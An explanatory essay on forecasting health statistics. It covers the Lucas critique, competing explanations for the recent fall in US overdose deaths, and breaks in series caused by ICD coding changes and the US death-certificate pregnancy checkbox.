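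A second series brings its own problems. Mielke and Christiansen cite a Swedish survey in which turnout was about 17% and measured incidence was four times higher among women than among men, which suggests that the participants were not typical. The lag between two series can also change. In *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, England's daily case counts ran about three days behind a random swab survey for most of 2020, seven days ahead of it in the first half of 2021, and one day behind it from September 2021. Some second series are worse than the first. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kenyan study in which 12% of people reported not wearing masks, but observers found nearly 90% without them.

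A population without the policy provides an observed baseline. If a neighbouring region has no programme and its cases have kept growing, the programme becomes a more plausible cause of the flat count. The comparison assumes that the two regions would have followed the same trend without the programme, and that their laboratories count cases in the same way.

A known date of change also helps. If growth had stopped in year 9, a programme that started in year 11 could not have stopped it. Interrupted time series studies use such dates to look for a change in level or slope when a policy begins. But people may take precautions before a law takes effect or adjust to it weeks later, as *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* warns. Researchers should therefore fix the expected delay in advance, since searching the data for the best-fitting delay can produce an effect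 where there is none. Even an exact date may help little when a policy responds to the disease. *Simulation-free estimation of an individual-based SEIR model*, a study of COVID-19 in Washington, D.C., concludes that the size of the epidemic, people's own caution and the timing of policy are often impossible to separate fully.

When the counting rules change, a statistical office can count the same events under both the old and new rules. For causes of death, this gives a comparability ratio. The method works only if someone plans the overlap or keeps the original records. In July 2023, the UK Health Security Agency stopped publishing deaths within 28 days of a positive COVID-19 test. According to *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, the agency could compare that measure with death registrations for a period in 2022.

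In the invented example, the three stories predict different results for each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | A: growth has ended | B: a programme cancelled the growth | C: laboratories missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in a random survey, year 10 to year 13 | No change | No change | Up 16% |
| Recorded cases in a similar region with no programme and unchanged testing, year 10 to year 13 | No change | Up 16% | Up 16% |
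| Cases in year 13, with testing restored to its year 10 level | 1,629 | 1,629 | 1,886 |

The ministry needs two kinds of evidence to identify the right explanation. The survey or the restored testing would show whether laboratories had missed cases, and data from the neighbouring region would show whether growth had ended there too.

### The Lucas critique

So far the question has been what caused the past. A ministry that is considering a new policy has a further problem, because the policy may change the relationships that the past data show. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument against the large statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies. These models had the form

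next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

where θ (theta) is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, economists fed different ones into the model and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, and that those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A change of policy changes the expectations and therefore θ.

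Suppose households spend 90% of any income they regard as lasting. Their incomes have always fluctuated, so they treat only 43% of a new rise as lasting until it has persisted for a while. A model fitted to their past behaviour will predict that an extra $100 a year raises spending by about $39 in the first year. If the government credibly announces that the $100 is permanent, households will spend $90 more in the first year, so the model's prediction will be wrong even though it described their past behaviour correctly.

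Lucas's calculations for tax credits on business investment show how large such errors could be. Economists had estimated the effect of a credit as if firms expected every change to be permanent. But a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy equipment before it ends. With plausible interest and depreciation rates, Lucas found that a one-year credit, coming after an average of five years without one, would raise the capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit. A month of free vaccination could likewise bring forward visits that people would have made anyway, and multiplying that month's figure by twelve would then overstate the effect of permanent free vaccination.

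In an epidemic, people respond to the level of infection as well as to the policy. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) simulates a city of 26,600 people who go out less as infections rise. The share who go out falls from about 76% when 1% of the population is infectious to about 59% when 8% is. A policymaker who ignores this orders a lockdown once 3.5% are infected, expecting a peak of about 13%. When the peak is only about 8%, the policymaker concludes that contacts have fallen permanently, updates the model and reopens the city once infections drop to about 1%. People see little infection around them and go out again. The second wave peaks at 14%, above the limit the policy was supposed to enforce.

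The size of the error varies with the setting. When the lockdown began at 5% instead, the second wave came close to the target, but separate lockdowns for each neighbourhood overshot their targets by more than 40%. Bisin and Moro kept the model simple and do not offer its figures as precise predictions. It does show how a policymaker can refit a model to the latest data and still make a serious mistake, because the new estimate describes behaviour at the current level of infection, which the policy will change.

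Policies can also change how cases are counted. A programme that pays clinics for each diagnosis will probably increase the share of cases detected, so recorded cases may rise while the disease declines. Memon and colleagues argue that epidemic models should therefore represent the true epidemic, the reporting system and people's responses separately. They fine-tuned a language model on COVID-19 data from all fifty US states to predict hospitalisation trends under different policies, and asked other language models to propose the policies. With proposals from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, simulated hospitalisations fell by 46.5% over six weeks, compared with 37.1% under the policies that states had adopted. Nobody can check the first figure, because no state followed the proposals. The training data contain fifty histories instead of one, but the states chose their policies partly in response to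 their own epidemics, so the data do not cleanly separate a policy's effect from the conditions that prompted it.

Some policy changes are too small to matter in this way. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha's 2003 argument that people may take a long time to notice a modest change and will behave as before until they do. Extending a clinic's opening hours by thirty minutes is probably a modest change in this sense, unlike closing every school.

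### Whether a forecaster needs causes

These problems may matter little to a forecaster who only wants next month's figure. Lucas wrote that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. He thought the economic models of his day forecast well over short periods, partly because their users kept adjusting them to recent errors. But he denied that this success showed the models could compare policies.

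*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts made in the winter of 2025. The forecasters could not identify from their data what share of COVID-19 infections the health system recorded. They set it to 100%, knowing this was wrong, and forecast recorded cases instead of infections. They judged this acceptable because surveillance effort was steady and the forecasts reached only 28 days ahead. Overall, they found that their real-time analyses performed reasonably well.

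A forecaster can extrapolate a series without knowing what drives it, as long as the mixture of causes stays stable. Suppose recorded cases grow by 5% a year because the disease grows by about 3% and the share of cases that get recorded grows by about 2%. Extending the 5% trend will work well for years, even if the forecaster attributes all of it to the disease. But if 80% of cases were recorded at the start, that share will reach 100% after about eleven years. Growth in recorded cases will then drop to 3%, and the forecaster could not have predicted the drop from the earlier counts alone.

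Modelling the causes does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. The model behind *A 12-month projection to September 2022 of the COVID-19 epidemic* represented infections, testing and deaths separately, and still underestimated new cases in the UK by 43% and deaths by 20%. The modellers attributed the shortfall in cases to the Omicron variants and the end of public health restrictions. They had also expected PCR tests to confirm 26% of cases, but only 21% were confirmed this way because policy had shifted towards rapid tests. Even if infections had matched the projection, that change would have lowered the PCR-confirmed count by about a fifth. The two errors partly offset each other in that count, but the modellers could see both because the model separated infections from testing.

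Some changes in the mixture are known in advance. In story C, the ministry has already paid for full testing from year 14. A forecaster who leaves this out because it does not show in the past counts will forecast 1,629 cases and may then mistake a 22% jump for an outbreak.

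## US drug overdose deaths: one curve, several explanations

For almost forty years, American overdose deaths were among the easiest health statistics to extrapolate, because their rate kept returning to the same exponential curve. In 2023, deaths began their longest fall on record. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the fall, which lead to very different forecasts.

### The exponential curve

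Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues (2018), in *Changing dynamics of the drug overdose epidemic in the United States*, examined the records of 599,255 Americans who died of accidental drug poisoning from 1979 through 2016. The yearly rate rose from 1.13 to 16.96 deaths per 100,000 people over that period, and a single formula described the rise:

rate in year y = 10^(−0.038 + 0.032 × (y − 1978))

The formula multiplies the rate by 10^0.032 each year, an increase of about 7.6%, so the rate doubles about every nine years. On a logarithmic scale the formula accounts for 99% of the variation in the rate, but the rate grew so much, fifteenfold, that the fit can be this high even when individual years are well off the curve. The recorded rate for 2016, for example, was 13% above the formula's 15.1. The curve also cannot continue forever. By 2070 it would put accidental overdose deaths at about 800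 per 100,000, not far below the current US death rate from all causes.

No single drug followed the curve. Cocaine was a leading cause of overdose deaths in 2005 and 2006, then prescription opioids overtook it, then heroin, and then fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far more potent than heroin. Methadone deaths rose until about 2007 and then fell, perhaps because state Medicaid programmes stopped favouring the drug for pain. Victims' ages and home regions also differed from drug to drug. Jalal and colleagues suggested that cheaper supply and social despair might be at work, but they had no mechanism to test and could not explain how such different epidemics added up to one smooth curve. They forecast that the epidemic would stay on the curve for "several more years", but the main reason to expect this was that it had done so until then.

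A forecaster extending the curve has to choose a starting point. The formula gives 21.8 deaths per 100,000 for 2021 and 29.2 for 2025. Applying the same growth to the recorded rate for 2016 gives 24.5 and 32.9 for the same years.

Checking these forecasts requires counting the same kinds of overdose death. Jalal and colleagues counted only accidental overdoses, whereas the totals in the news also include suicides, homicides and deaths of undetermined intent. Accidents made up roughly 85% of the total at the time of their paper. If the share has since stayed between 85% and 100%, the accidental rate lies in the range shown in the last column below. The rates for all overdoses through 2023 come from *Decline in US Drug Overdose Deaths by Region, Substance, and Demographics* (Post, Ciccarone and colleagues, 2025), and the 2025 rate comes from *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose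 deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026).

| Year | Curve extended from the 2016 rate | All overdoses, recorded | Accidental overdoses, likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 18.3–21.5 |
| 2021 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 27.3–32.1 |
| 2023 | 28.4 | 31.4 | 26.6–31.4 |
| 2025 | 32.9 | about 21 | 18–21 |

The forecast that deaths would follow the curve for several more years was fairly accurate. Deaths were well above the curve in 2021, but seven years after the data ended they were again close to it. Anyone who took the flat years from 2017 to 2019 for the end of the epidemic would have been badly wrong by 2021. Relying on the curve in 2023 would also have led to a large error by 2025, when it gave a rate at least 50% above the true one.

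The series also combines data from two coding systems, because the United States moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 1999. Dasgupta's long-run chart shows the rate jumping from 3.5 in 1998 to 6 in 1999. The new codes probably explain only part of that jump. The accidental rate stayed close to its smooth curve, which gives 4.0 for 1998 and 4.3 for 1999, so the chart probably also switches from accidental deaths to all overdoses in 1999. Separating the two effects would require a comparability ratio for the code change.

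### The decline so far

Total overdose deaths fell 24.4%, from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, according to *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, CDC, December 2026). For 2025 there is only a provisional estimate of 69,973, from CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The provisional estimate for 2024 was 81,313, higher than the final figure partly because provisional counts include foreign residents. In August 2026, CDC put the total for the year to March 2026 at 67,798. The newest estimate, reported by Dasgupta, is 66,937 for the year to April 2026, 40.5% below the peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023.

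The fall has slowed to about 12% a year, and deaths have not fallen everywhere. In the year to March 2026, they rose in 430 counties and fell in 842 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). This comparison leaves out nearly half of all counties because the CDC withholds small counts. In 2025, deaths rose by 10% or more in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado.

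The dates of the turning points matter for judging the explanations. Post and colleagues looked for them with joinpoint regression, which fits connected straight lines to a series and tests where the slope changes. They used the death rate over the preceding twelve months. The rate rose until September 2017, was nearly flat for two years, and rose sharply from September 2019 to October 2021. It then barely moved until August 2023, when it began to fall, and from February 2024 it fell more than twice as fast.

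Forecasters had reason to doubt at first that the trend had changed. Between January 1999 and October 2023, the monthly death rate fell 143 times, but never for more than five months in a row. Provisional data can also mislead, as they did when they showed a spike in January 2025 that proved false. By February 2026, however, the twelve-month rate had fallen for 33 months in a row, according to *The Deceleration That Refused to Die* (Post, 2026).

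### How the baseline decides the verdict

In *Public health implications of recent declines in fatal drug overdoses*, Holtgrave, Clear and McDonald (2024), three officials of New York State's health department, estimated how many deaths the decline had averted. They fitted a straight line to annual US overdose deaths for the years ending May 2019 through May 2023 and extended it by one year. The line gave 129,650 deaths for the year to May 2024. The provisional count was 98,820, so their estimate was 30,830 deaths averted.

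The straight line had an R² of 0.945, and Holtgrave and colleagues considered the fit so strong that they did not report any other curve. But five points that surge and then level off can lie close to a straight line that predicts the sixth badly. The total for the year to May 2023 was 113,211, so the line implied a jump of 16,439 deaths in a single year, although the rate had hardly moved since late 2021. That jump, which never happened, accounts for more than half of the estimated averted deaths. The other 14,391 are the actual fall from one year to the next. At $13.0 million per life, a standard value in federal cost-benefit analysis, the straight line raises the estimated benefit from $187 billion to $401 billion.

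In *Recent Drug Overdose Mortality Decline Compared With Pre–COVID-19 Trend*, Kiang and Humphreys (2025) fitted a separate joinpoint model to the age-standardised overdose death rates of 48 states and the District of Columbia from 1999 to 2019. They extended each model to 2023 and checked whether the recorded rates fell outside its 95% interval. In 26 of the 49 places, the rate was higher than expected in all four years from 2020 to 2023, and in nine more it was higher in three of the four. They concluded that the recent decline in overdose deaths might largely reflect the fading of the pandemic's effects.

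The two studies cover different periods, since Kiang and Humphreys's data end in December 2023, but their conclusions differ mainly because they use different baselines. The table shows this by comparing the same count of 98,820 with several baselines. Its second and fourth rows are rough calculations based on a population of about 336 million.

| Baseline for the year to May 2024 | Expected deaths | Verdict on 98,820 deaths |
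|---|---|---|
| Straight line through 2019–2023 | 129,650 | 30,830 fewer |
| Growth of 7.6% a year from the 2016 rate for all overdoses | about 114,000 | about 15,000 fewer |
| Same number as the year before | 113,211 | 14,391 fewer |
| Same death rate as in 2019 | about 72,000 | about 27,000 more |

Each baseline has a legitimate use. The year before is the natural comparison for judging whether things are improving, and the 2019 rate is suited to judging whether the pandemic surge is over. None of them shows what caused the difference, so "averted" is too strong a word for any of these gaps. The straight line through the surge is the hardest to defend, because it assumes that an exceptional rise, which had just stopped, would have resumed.

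Both studies also made forecasts that later data can test. Holtgrave and colleagues started from the 2023 total and assumed that deaths would keep falling at the latest yearly rate, 12.71%. This gave 94,553 deaths for 2024 and 82,534 for 2025. The provisional totals were 81,313 and 69,973, so both forecasts were about 13,000 too high. Kiang and Humphreys warned that deaths in the West might rise, and in several western states they did. But in early 2025 one of the researchers said that the country was still "on a longer term growth curve", according to Healio's *Yearly overdose deaths equal an entire Vietnam War despite receding pandemic-era spike* (2025). By the end of that year the national rate was slightly below its 2019 level.

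### A shortage of fentanyl

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that fentanyl suddenly became scarce in 2023. Dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting their product instead of raising prices, so scarcity should lower purity. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 11% at the end of 2024 (Petrova 2026, *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*). The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. On Reddit, complaints of a "drought" multiplied from July 2023.

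Opioid deaths in Canada also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. A crackdown on Mexican cartels or at the southern border should have left Canada unaffected, because Canadian producers make their own fentanyl, while the United States receives the finished drug from Mexico. Both supply chains depend on chemicals from China, so Chinese controls on those chemicals are the most plausible cause of the shortage, according to the study.

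Urine tests provide separate evidence that fentanyl became weaker. Tanz and colleagues found that fentanyl concentrations among US patients in addiction treatment fell between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026 by 38% in the Northeast, 34% in the Midwest and 65% in the South. In the West, they fell by 59% until the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268% to about 50% above their starting level. Over roughly the same period, powder, which is usually more potent, displaced counterfeit pills at the scenes of overdose deaths in the West. Patients in treatment may not be typical of all users, but concentrations rose in the same region where deaths rose in several states.

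The evidence that China played a role is weaker. China and the United States agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, several months after deaths began to fall. In *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, Midgette and Reuter (2026) acknowledge that critics doubt China took effective action before June 2023, but reply that the Drug Enforcement Administration reported in 2025 that many Mexican producers were having trouble obtaining key chemicals. Reuter also co-wrote the supply-shock study.

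A shortage in mid-2023 also cannot explain why deaths stopped rising before then. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* notes that deaths per calendar year peaked in 2022. According to Dasgupta, 45 states reached their highest rates before the middle of 2023. Midgette and Reuter argue that the shock sped up declines that had already begun and reversed the trend in states where deaths were still rising. That fits the steep fall after February 2024, but the plateau before it would need another cause.

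### The end of pandemic payments

In January 2026 Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who helped write the exponential-curve paper, proposed that the end of pandemic stimulus payments helped bring deaths down. They suggested that the federal payments to households in 2020 and 2021 gave some people more money for drugs, and that deaths fell back as the money ran out.

Dasgupta cites an estimate that factors related to COVID-19 and its restrictions could account for up to 49% of the increase in overdose deaths in 2020. But Post and colleagues date the start of the surge to September 2019, before the pandemic. The last general round of stimulus payments went out in spring 2021, which fits the end of the surge that October better than it fits the fall in deaths that began almost two years later.

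If extra cash had driven the rise in overdose deaths, deaths without fentanyl should have risen too. Midgette and Reuter report that these have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018, while deaths with fentanyl rose and then halved. Some of the cash may have gone to people whose cocaine or methamphetamine contained fentanyl, so this evidence is not decisive, but it favours explanations specific to fentanyl.

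If the payments caused only a temporary rise in deaths, the death rate should have returned to its earlier trend once the payments ended. Jalal and colleagues' exponential curve gives about 33 accidental deaths per 100,000 for 2025, far above the actual rate. The end of the payments could therefore explain the whole decline only if the exponential trend had already ended before the pandemic.

### Saturation and fewer people at risk

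Fentanyl began to replace heroin in the eastern United States around 2013 and spread westward. Users who switched from heroin to fentanyl faced a higher risk of death, so deaths rose as long as people were switching. Once almost nobody was left to switch, the risk stopped rising. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues, 2025), a study by CDC researchers, calls this state saturation. The share of drug seizures containing fentanyl levelled off by 2023, as saturation would imply.

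Saturation alone produces a plateau. For deaths to fall, the number of users or the danger to each of them must also fall, and Dowell and colleagues argue that the number of users has been shrinking for years. They write opioid deaths as a product:

deaths = people at risk × overdoses per person at risk × share of overdoses that are fatal

From 2016 to 2023, 496,716 people died of opioid overdoses. If the number of people at risk had stayed at its 2016 level, the formula gives 606,499 deaths, or 109,783 more. If instead the probability that an overdose involved fentanyl had stayed at its 2016 level, it gives 236,692, or 260,024 fewer. A decline in the number of people at risk could therefore have held deaths down for years while the spread of fentanyl hid its effect.

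The number of people at risk is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes from a national household survey, which implies that 816,000 people used fentanyl in 2023. Midgette and Reuter believe the survey greatly underestimates fentanyl use, partly because many people who bought adulterated stimulants did not know they were taking it. The number at risk may have fallen because fewer people are starting to use opioids. Doctors wrote 37.5 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2023, down from 46.8 in 2019. Many users have also died, and Post and colleagues suggest that the people most vulnerable to overdose may have been among the first to die.

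About 70,000 people died of fentanyl overdoses in 2022, or about one in twelve users if the survey figure is correct. At that rate, with no new users, deaths would reduce the number of users by about 16% in two years, whereas fentanyl deaths halved in roughly that time. The reduction would be smaller still if the true number of users is several times higher. The loss of users through death could explain the halving only if a small group at very high risk accounted for most deaths. New York City's record makes this less likely. Fentanyl arrived there early, but overdose deaths doubled from 1,497 in 2019 to 3,026 in 2022, when the most vulnerable users should already have died.

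Fentanyl spread in the West from around 2018, so if saturation explains the decline, deaths there should have peaked later than in the East, and they did. But the Buehler Center for Health Policy and Economics' *Overdose Deaths Rise in the West* (2026) describes the West as the last region to slow and among the first to show renewed growth. The switch from fentanyl pills to powder may explain the renewed growth, since the danger to each user can rise again after fentanyl has replaced heroin.

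### Naloxone, treatment and safer use

Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in March 2023, a few months before deaths began to fall. The number of overdoses seems to have fallen too, which bystanders' use of naloxone alone would not explain. Midgette and Reuter report that ambulance calls involving naloxone fell from between 32,000 and 37,000 a month in 2022 to between 23,000 and 26,000 by 2025. The share of calls in which someone had given naloxone before the ambulance arrived rose only from about 16% to 20%, and better record-keeping probably explains much of that rise. Ambulance data would miss people who recovered without anyone calling for help, so they may understate naloxone's contribution. However, Canada made the drug available without a prescription in 2016, and its deaths began to fall at about the same time as America's.

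The evidence on treatment is similar. In January 2023 Congress abolished the special waiver doctors needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. Over the following year, the number of monthly prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients changed little. The HEALing Communities Study, a $344 million federal trial, gave some communities a package of overdose education, naloxone and treatment and compared them with others. It found no statistically significant reduction in overdose deaths. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but its result makes these measures an unlikely cause of a 40% national decline.

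Users may also have changed their behaviour. Xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe skin wounds, was in about 20% of fentanyl powder in early 2022 and almost 40% two years later. In interviews with 52 people in two Midwestern cities who had recently experienced an overdose reversal, 46 said they had responded by using less, changing how they took the drug or stopping altogether. Xylazine spread from east to west, as the decline in deaths did. But 52 interviews cannot show how much of the national decline such changes in behaviour explain, and people tend to overstate them.

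### Several causes at once

An October 2026 white paper from Johns Hopkins University, summarised by Dasgupta, examines drug supply, behaviour and interventions together. It cautions against treating a single outside event in 2023 as the national turning point, because states peaked at such different times. It compares the surge to successive tsunami waves, with overdose deaths accelerating at about the times COVID-19 variants arrived, most clearly in the South. A companion paper finds that homicides are on course for a 46% fall from their 2022 peak. Homicides do not depend on the purity of fentanyl, so the parallel decline may point to a wider recovery from the pandemic. But two national series falling together are weak evidence of a common cause, and the parallel could be a coincidence.

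Midgette and Reuter also expect that a combination of factors explains the decline, and CDC has not estimated how much each one contributed. The evidence is strongest for weaker fentanyl as a cause of the steep fall after 2023, and fairly good for saturation as a cause of the plateau before it, but it is not enough to divide the decline precisely among the factors. For a forecaster, the explanations differ mainly in what would make deaths rise again.

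| Explanation | Forecast | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl shortage | Deaths stay low while the shortage lasts, then rebound | Producers find other chemicals or suppliers |
| End of pandemic payments | Deaths return to their pre-2020 path and follow it | New payments, or a wrong estimate of the path |
| Saturation and fewer users | A plateau or a slow decline | A more potent drug, or more new users |
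| Naloxone and treatment | Further falls as programmes reach more people | Cuts to the programmes |
| Several causes | Different paths in different regions | Any of the above |

Driscoll (2026), in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, reports that past controls on drug-making chemicals often had only short-lived effects, although the current decline in overdose deaths has already lasted longer than experts expected. The West may be an early case of a rebound in deaths.

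These disagreements lead to very different forecasts for 2030. Starting from 69,973 deaths in 2025 and ignoring population growth, a continued fall of 14% a year would give about 33,000 deaths, a plateau about 70,000, and a return to growth of 7.6% a year about 101,000. The national series fits the start of any of these paths, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as the urine tests.

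### How the older simulations fared

Simulation models are an alternative to extending a curve. They divide the population into groups, such as people who misuse prescription opioids, people who use heroin or fentanyl, and people in treatment, and estimate how many people move between groups or die each year. Because these models represent causes explicitly, one might expect them to handle a turning point better.

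In 2019 Qiushi Chen and colleagues projected that yearly opioid deaths would rise from 33,100 in 2015 to 81,700 in 2025, with 700,400 deaths in total from 2016 to 2025. CDC's provisional figure for 2025 is 44,564, so the projection for that year was 83% too high. Adding CDC's estimates for 2024 and 2025 to the 496,716 deaths from 2016 to 2023 gives about 597,000, so the projected total was 17% too high. The total was closer because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. Opioid deaths reached about 80,000 by 2022, three years earlier than projected, and then fell far below the projection.

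A year after Chen's study, Jeromie Ballreich and colleagues projected 484,429 opioid deaths from 2020 to 2029 if nothing changed. About 310,000 people died in the first four years, and provisional figures for 2024 and 2025 bring the total to about 410,000, or 85% of the projection. The total will stay below the projection only if deaths average fewer than about 18,600 a year from 2026 to 2029, less than half the 2025 figure. At the 2025 rate, it would pass the projection in 2027.

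Some models projected a decline. Dowell and colleagues cite two, published in 2021 and 2022, one of which correctly put the peak in 2023. Midgette and Reuter describe a model that projected opioid deaths would fall from 80,000 in 2022 to 60,000 in 2032. Opioid deaths were already below 60,000 in 2024, so the decline was faster than projected.

The models all had trouble with the risk of death per user. Initiation, treatment and relapse change gradually, and surveys measure them at least roughly. The risk of death depends on the strength of the drugs on sale, which can double or halve within two years. Chen's and Ballreich's models could not have predicted that fentanyl would become so widespread during the pandemic or so much weaker after it. A simulation that includes the drug supply still needs a forecast of that supply, and federal monitoring now provides less of the data needed to make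 one. The Drug Enforcement Administration stopped giving outside researchers its detailed figures on price and purity in 2017, and a programme that interviewed people in jail about drug markets ended in 2013.

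## Changes in definitions, codes and coverage

The overdose series turned down in 2023 because fewer people were dying. Other health series have jumped or collapsed while the disease stayed much the same, because an agency changed its codes, its forms, its definition of a case or the set of places that report to it. Such a change probably caused part of the 1999 jump in the recorded overdose rate. These breaks are easier to handle than most because they are usually deliberate and their dates are recorded, but their size is hard to estimate.

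### Pneumonia and the 1999 codes

American deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. The United States had switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 on 1 January 1999. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, compared with 5,000 in ICD-9, and it also changed the rules for choosing the underlying cause of death, which is the change that affected the pneumonia count. If a man had a stroke, caught pneumonia and died, and his doctor listed pneumonia as the cause and the stroke as a contributing condition, a coder using ICD-9 might well have chosen pneumonia. A coder using ICD-10 would choose the stroke, because ICD-10 treats pneumonia as the direct consequence of many more conditions.

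To measure the effect, NCHS used bridge coding, which means coding the same deaths under both systems. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 death records from 1996, 80% of that year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause they calculated

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

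Both counts describe the same deaths, so no real change in health can affect the ratio. For influenza and pneumonia it was 0.6982.

An analyst can then splice the series by multiplying the old figures by the ratio. For 1998 this gives 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144 deaths, so the real fall to 1999 was 0.7%. The adjustment lowers the age-standardised rate for 1998 from 34.6 to 24.2 per 100,000, so the fall to the 1999 rate of 23.5 is 2.9% instead of 32.1%. Dividing the 1999 figure by the ratio gives the same percentage change on the old basis, but forecasts of the figures NCHS will publish need the new basis.

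Without this step, a long forecast would be far too low. The code change lowered the count by about 27,700 deaths at once. The drift of a random walk estimated from the ten yearly changes up to 1999 would therefore include an extra fall of about 2,800 deaths a year. Twenty years ahead, the forecast would be about 55,000 deaths too low, which is most of the 1999 total.

Deaths no longer coded to pneumonia went mainly to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and septicaemia. Septicaemia had a ratio of 1.1949. Heart disease gained deaths from pneumonia but lost more under another rule, which made coders ignore cardiac arrest when the certificate named something more specific, so its ratio was 0.9858. Because the ratio measures net change, even a ratio of exactly 1 can hide large movements of deaths into and out of a category.

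The method breaks down for Alzheimer's disease. ICD-9 coders filed "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under a separate heading, presenile dementia, and ICD-10 merged nearly all of those deaths into Alzheimer's disease. The ratio for 1996 was 1.5536. But doctors were increasingly writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia", and between 1996 and 1998 deaths under presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those under the ICD-9 heading for Alzheimer's rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Dividing the two headings' combined deaths by those under the Alzheimer's heading gives a ratio of about 1.69 for 1998.

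NCHS's final count of Alzheimer's deaths for 1999 was 44,536, which is 96% above the raw 1998 figure, 26% above that figure multiplied by the 1996 ratio, and 16% above the same figure multiplied by the 1998 ratio. In 1998, deaths under the old heading grew by 1.1%, whereas deaths under the two headings together grew by 6.4%. Multiplying the old series by a constant therefore corrects its level but not its growth rate.

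Some ratios also depended on later coding decisions. Coders at first applied the ICD-10 rule that a death counts as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate says "motor", which gave a ratio of 0.8527. NCHS then decided that an accident on a highway or road was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. CDC warns against applying national ratios to particular ages, races or sexes. For example, if older people who die with pneumonia more often have another serious disease listed on the certificate, their ratio will be lower than the national one.

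Anderson and colleagues could not give reliable ratios for causes whose records the coding software rejected for manual review. Maternal deaths were among them.

### The pregnancy checkbox

In official statistics, a maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy brought on or made worse. The rate is the number of these deaths per 100,000 live births. Doctors often left the pregnancy off the death certificate, so in 2003 a checkbox was added to the standard US certificate to show whether the woman had been pregnant when she died or in the year before. States adopted it at different times, until 2017.

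A phased change like this produces no visible jump in national figures. Suppose the recorded rate is 10 in every state without the checkbox and 20 in every state with it, and that states with a tenth of all births adopt it each year. Then

national rate = 10 + 10 × share of births in states with the checkbox

and the national rate rises by exactly 1 a year for ten years, then stops. The series looks like a steady deterioration in women's health, and a trend forecast would continue it past the point at which no state is left to change.

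The actual rate behaved somewhat like this, rising among women aged 15 to 44 from 9.66 in 2000 to 23.42 in 2020. In 2013, certificates wrongly recorded 147 women aged 85 or over as pregnant at death or in the previous year. NCHS concluded that the checkbox accounted for the whole increase from 2003 to 2017, according to *Good News* (2024), a press release from the medical publisher Elsevier. The agency published no official rate for eleven years. When it resumed publication with data for 2018, it stopped using the checkbox for women over 44, as *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* describes. NCHS staff later wrote to the medical journal JAMA to criticise a trend study that had ignored the checkbox, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How the false narrative of skyrocketing maternal mortality gained traction* (2024).

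The argument continued after the new rules because the official rate kept climbing. It stood at 17.4 in 2018 and 20.1 a year later, then jumped to 23.8 in the first pandemic year and 32.9 in 2021. K.S. Joseph of the University of British Columbia and colleagues (2024) proposed ignoring the checkbox and counting only deaths where the certifier mentioned pregnancy among the causes. Between 1999–2002 and 2018–2021, the rate rose from 9.65 to 23.6 by the official method but only from 10.2 to 10.4 by theirs, as TechTarget reported. Deaths from direct obstetric causes, such as pre-eclampsia and infection, declined. They also found signs that the checkbox was bringing in unrelated deaths. Recorded maternal deaths among women with cancer had risen 46-fold, and deaths identified by the checkbox were much more likely to have a single cause written on the certificate, which suggested careless certification.

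CDC replied that it "disagrees with the findings" and that the method was known to produce "a substantial undercount", according to NPR (2024). Before the pregnancy checkbox was added, death certificates missed many maternal deaths, and a method that relies on the certifier's words again will miss them too. A spokesperson added that the study gave no evidence of the size of any overcount, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC responds to maternal death rate study, refutes claims*. Joseph accepted part of the criticism, telling NPR that the official system overestimated the rate but that finding the true one was "not a simple issue". His study leaves out suicides after childbirth.

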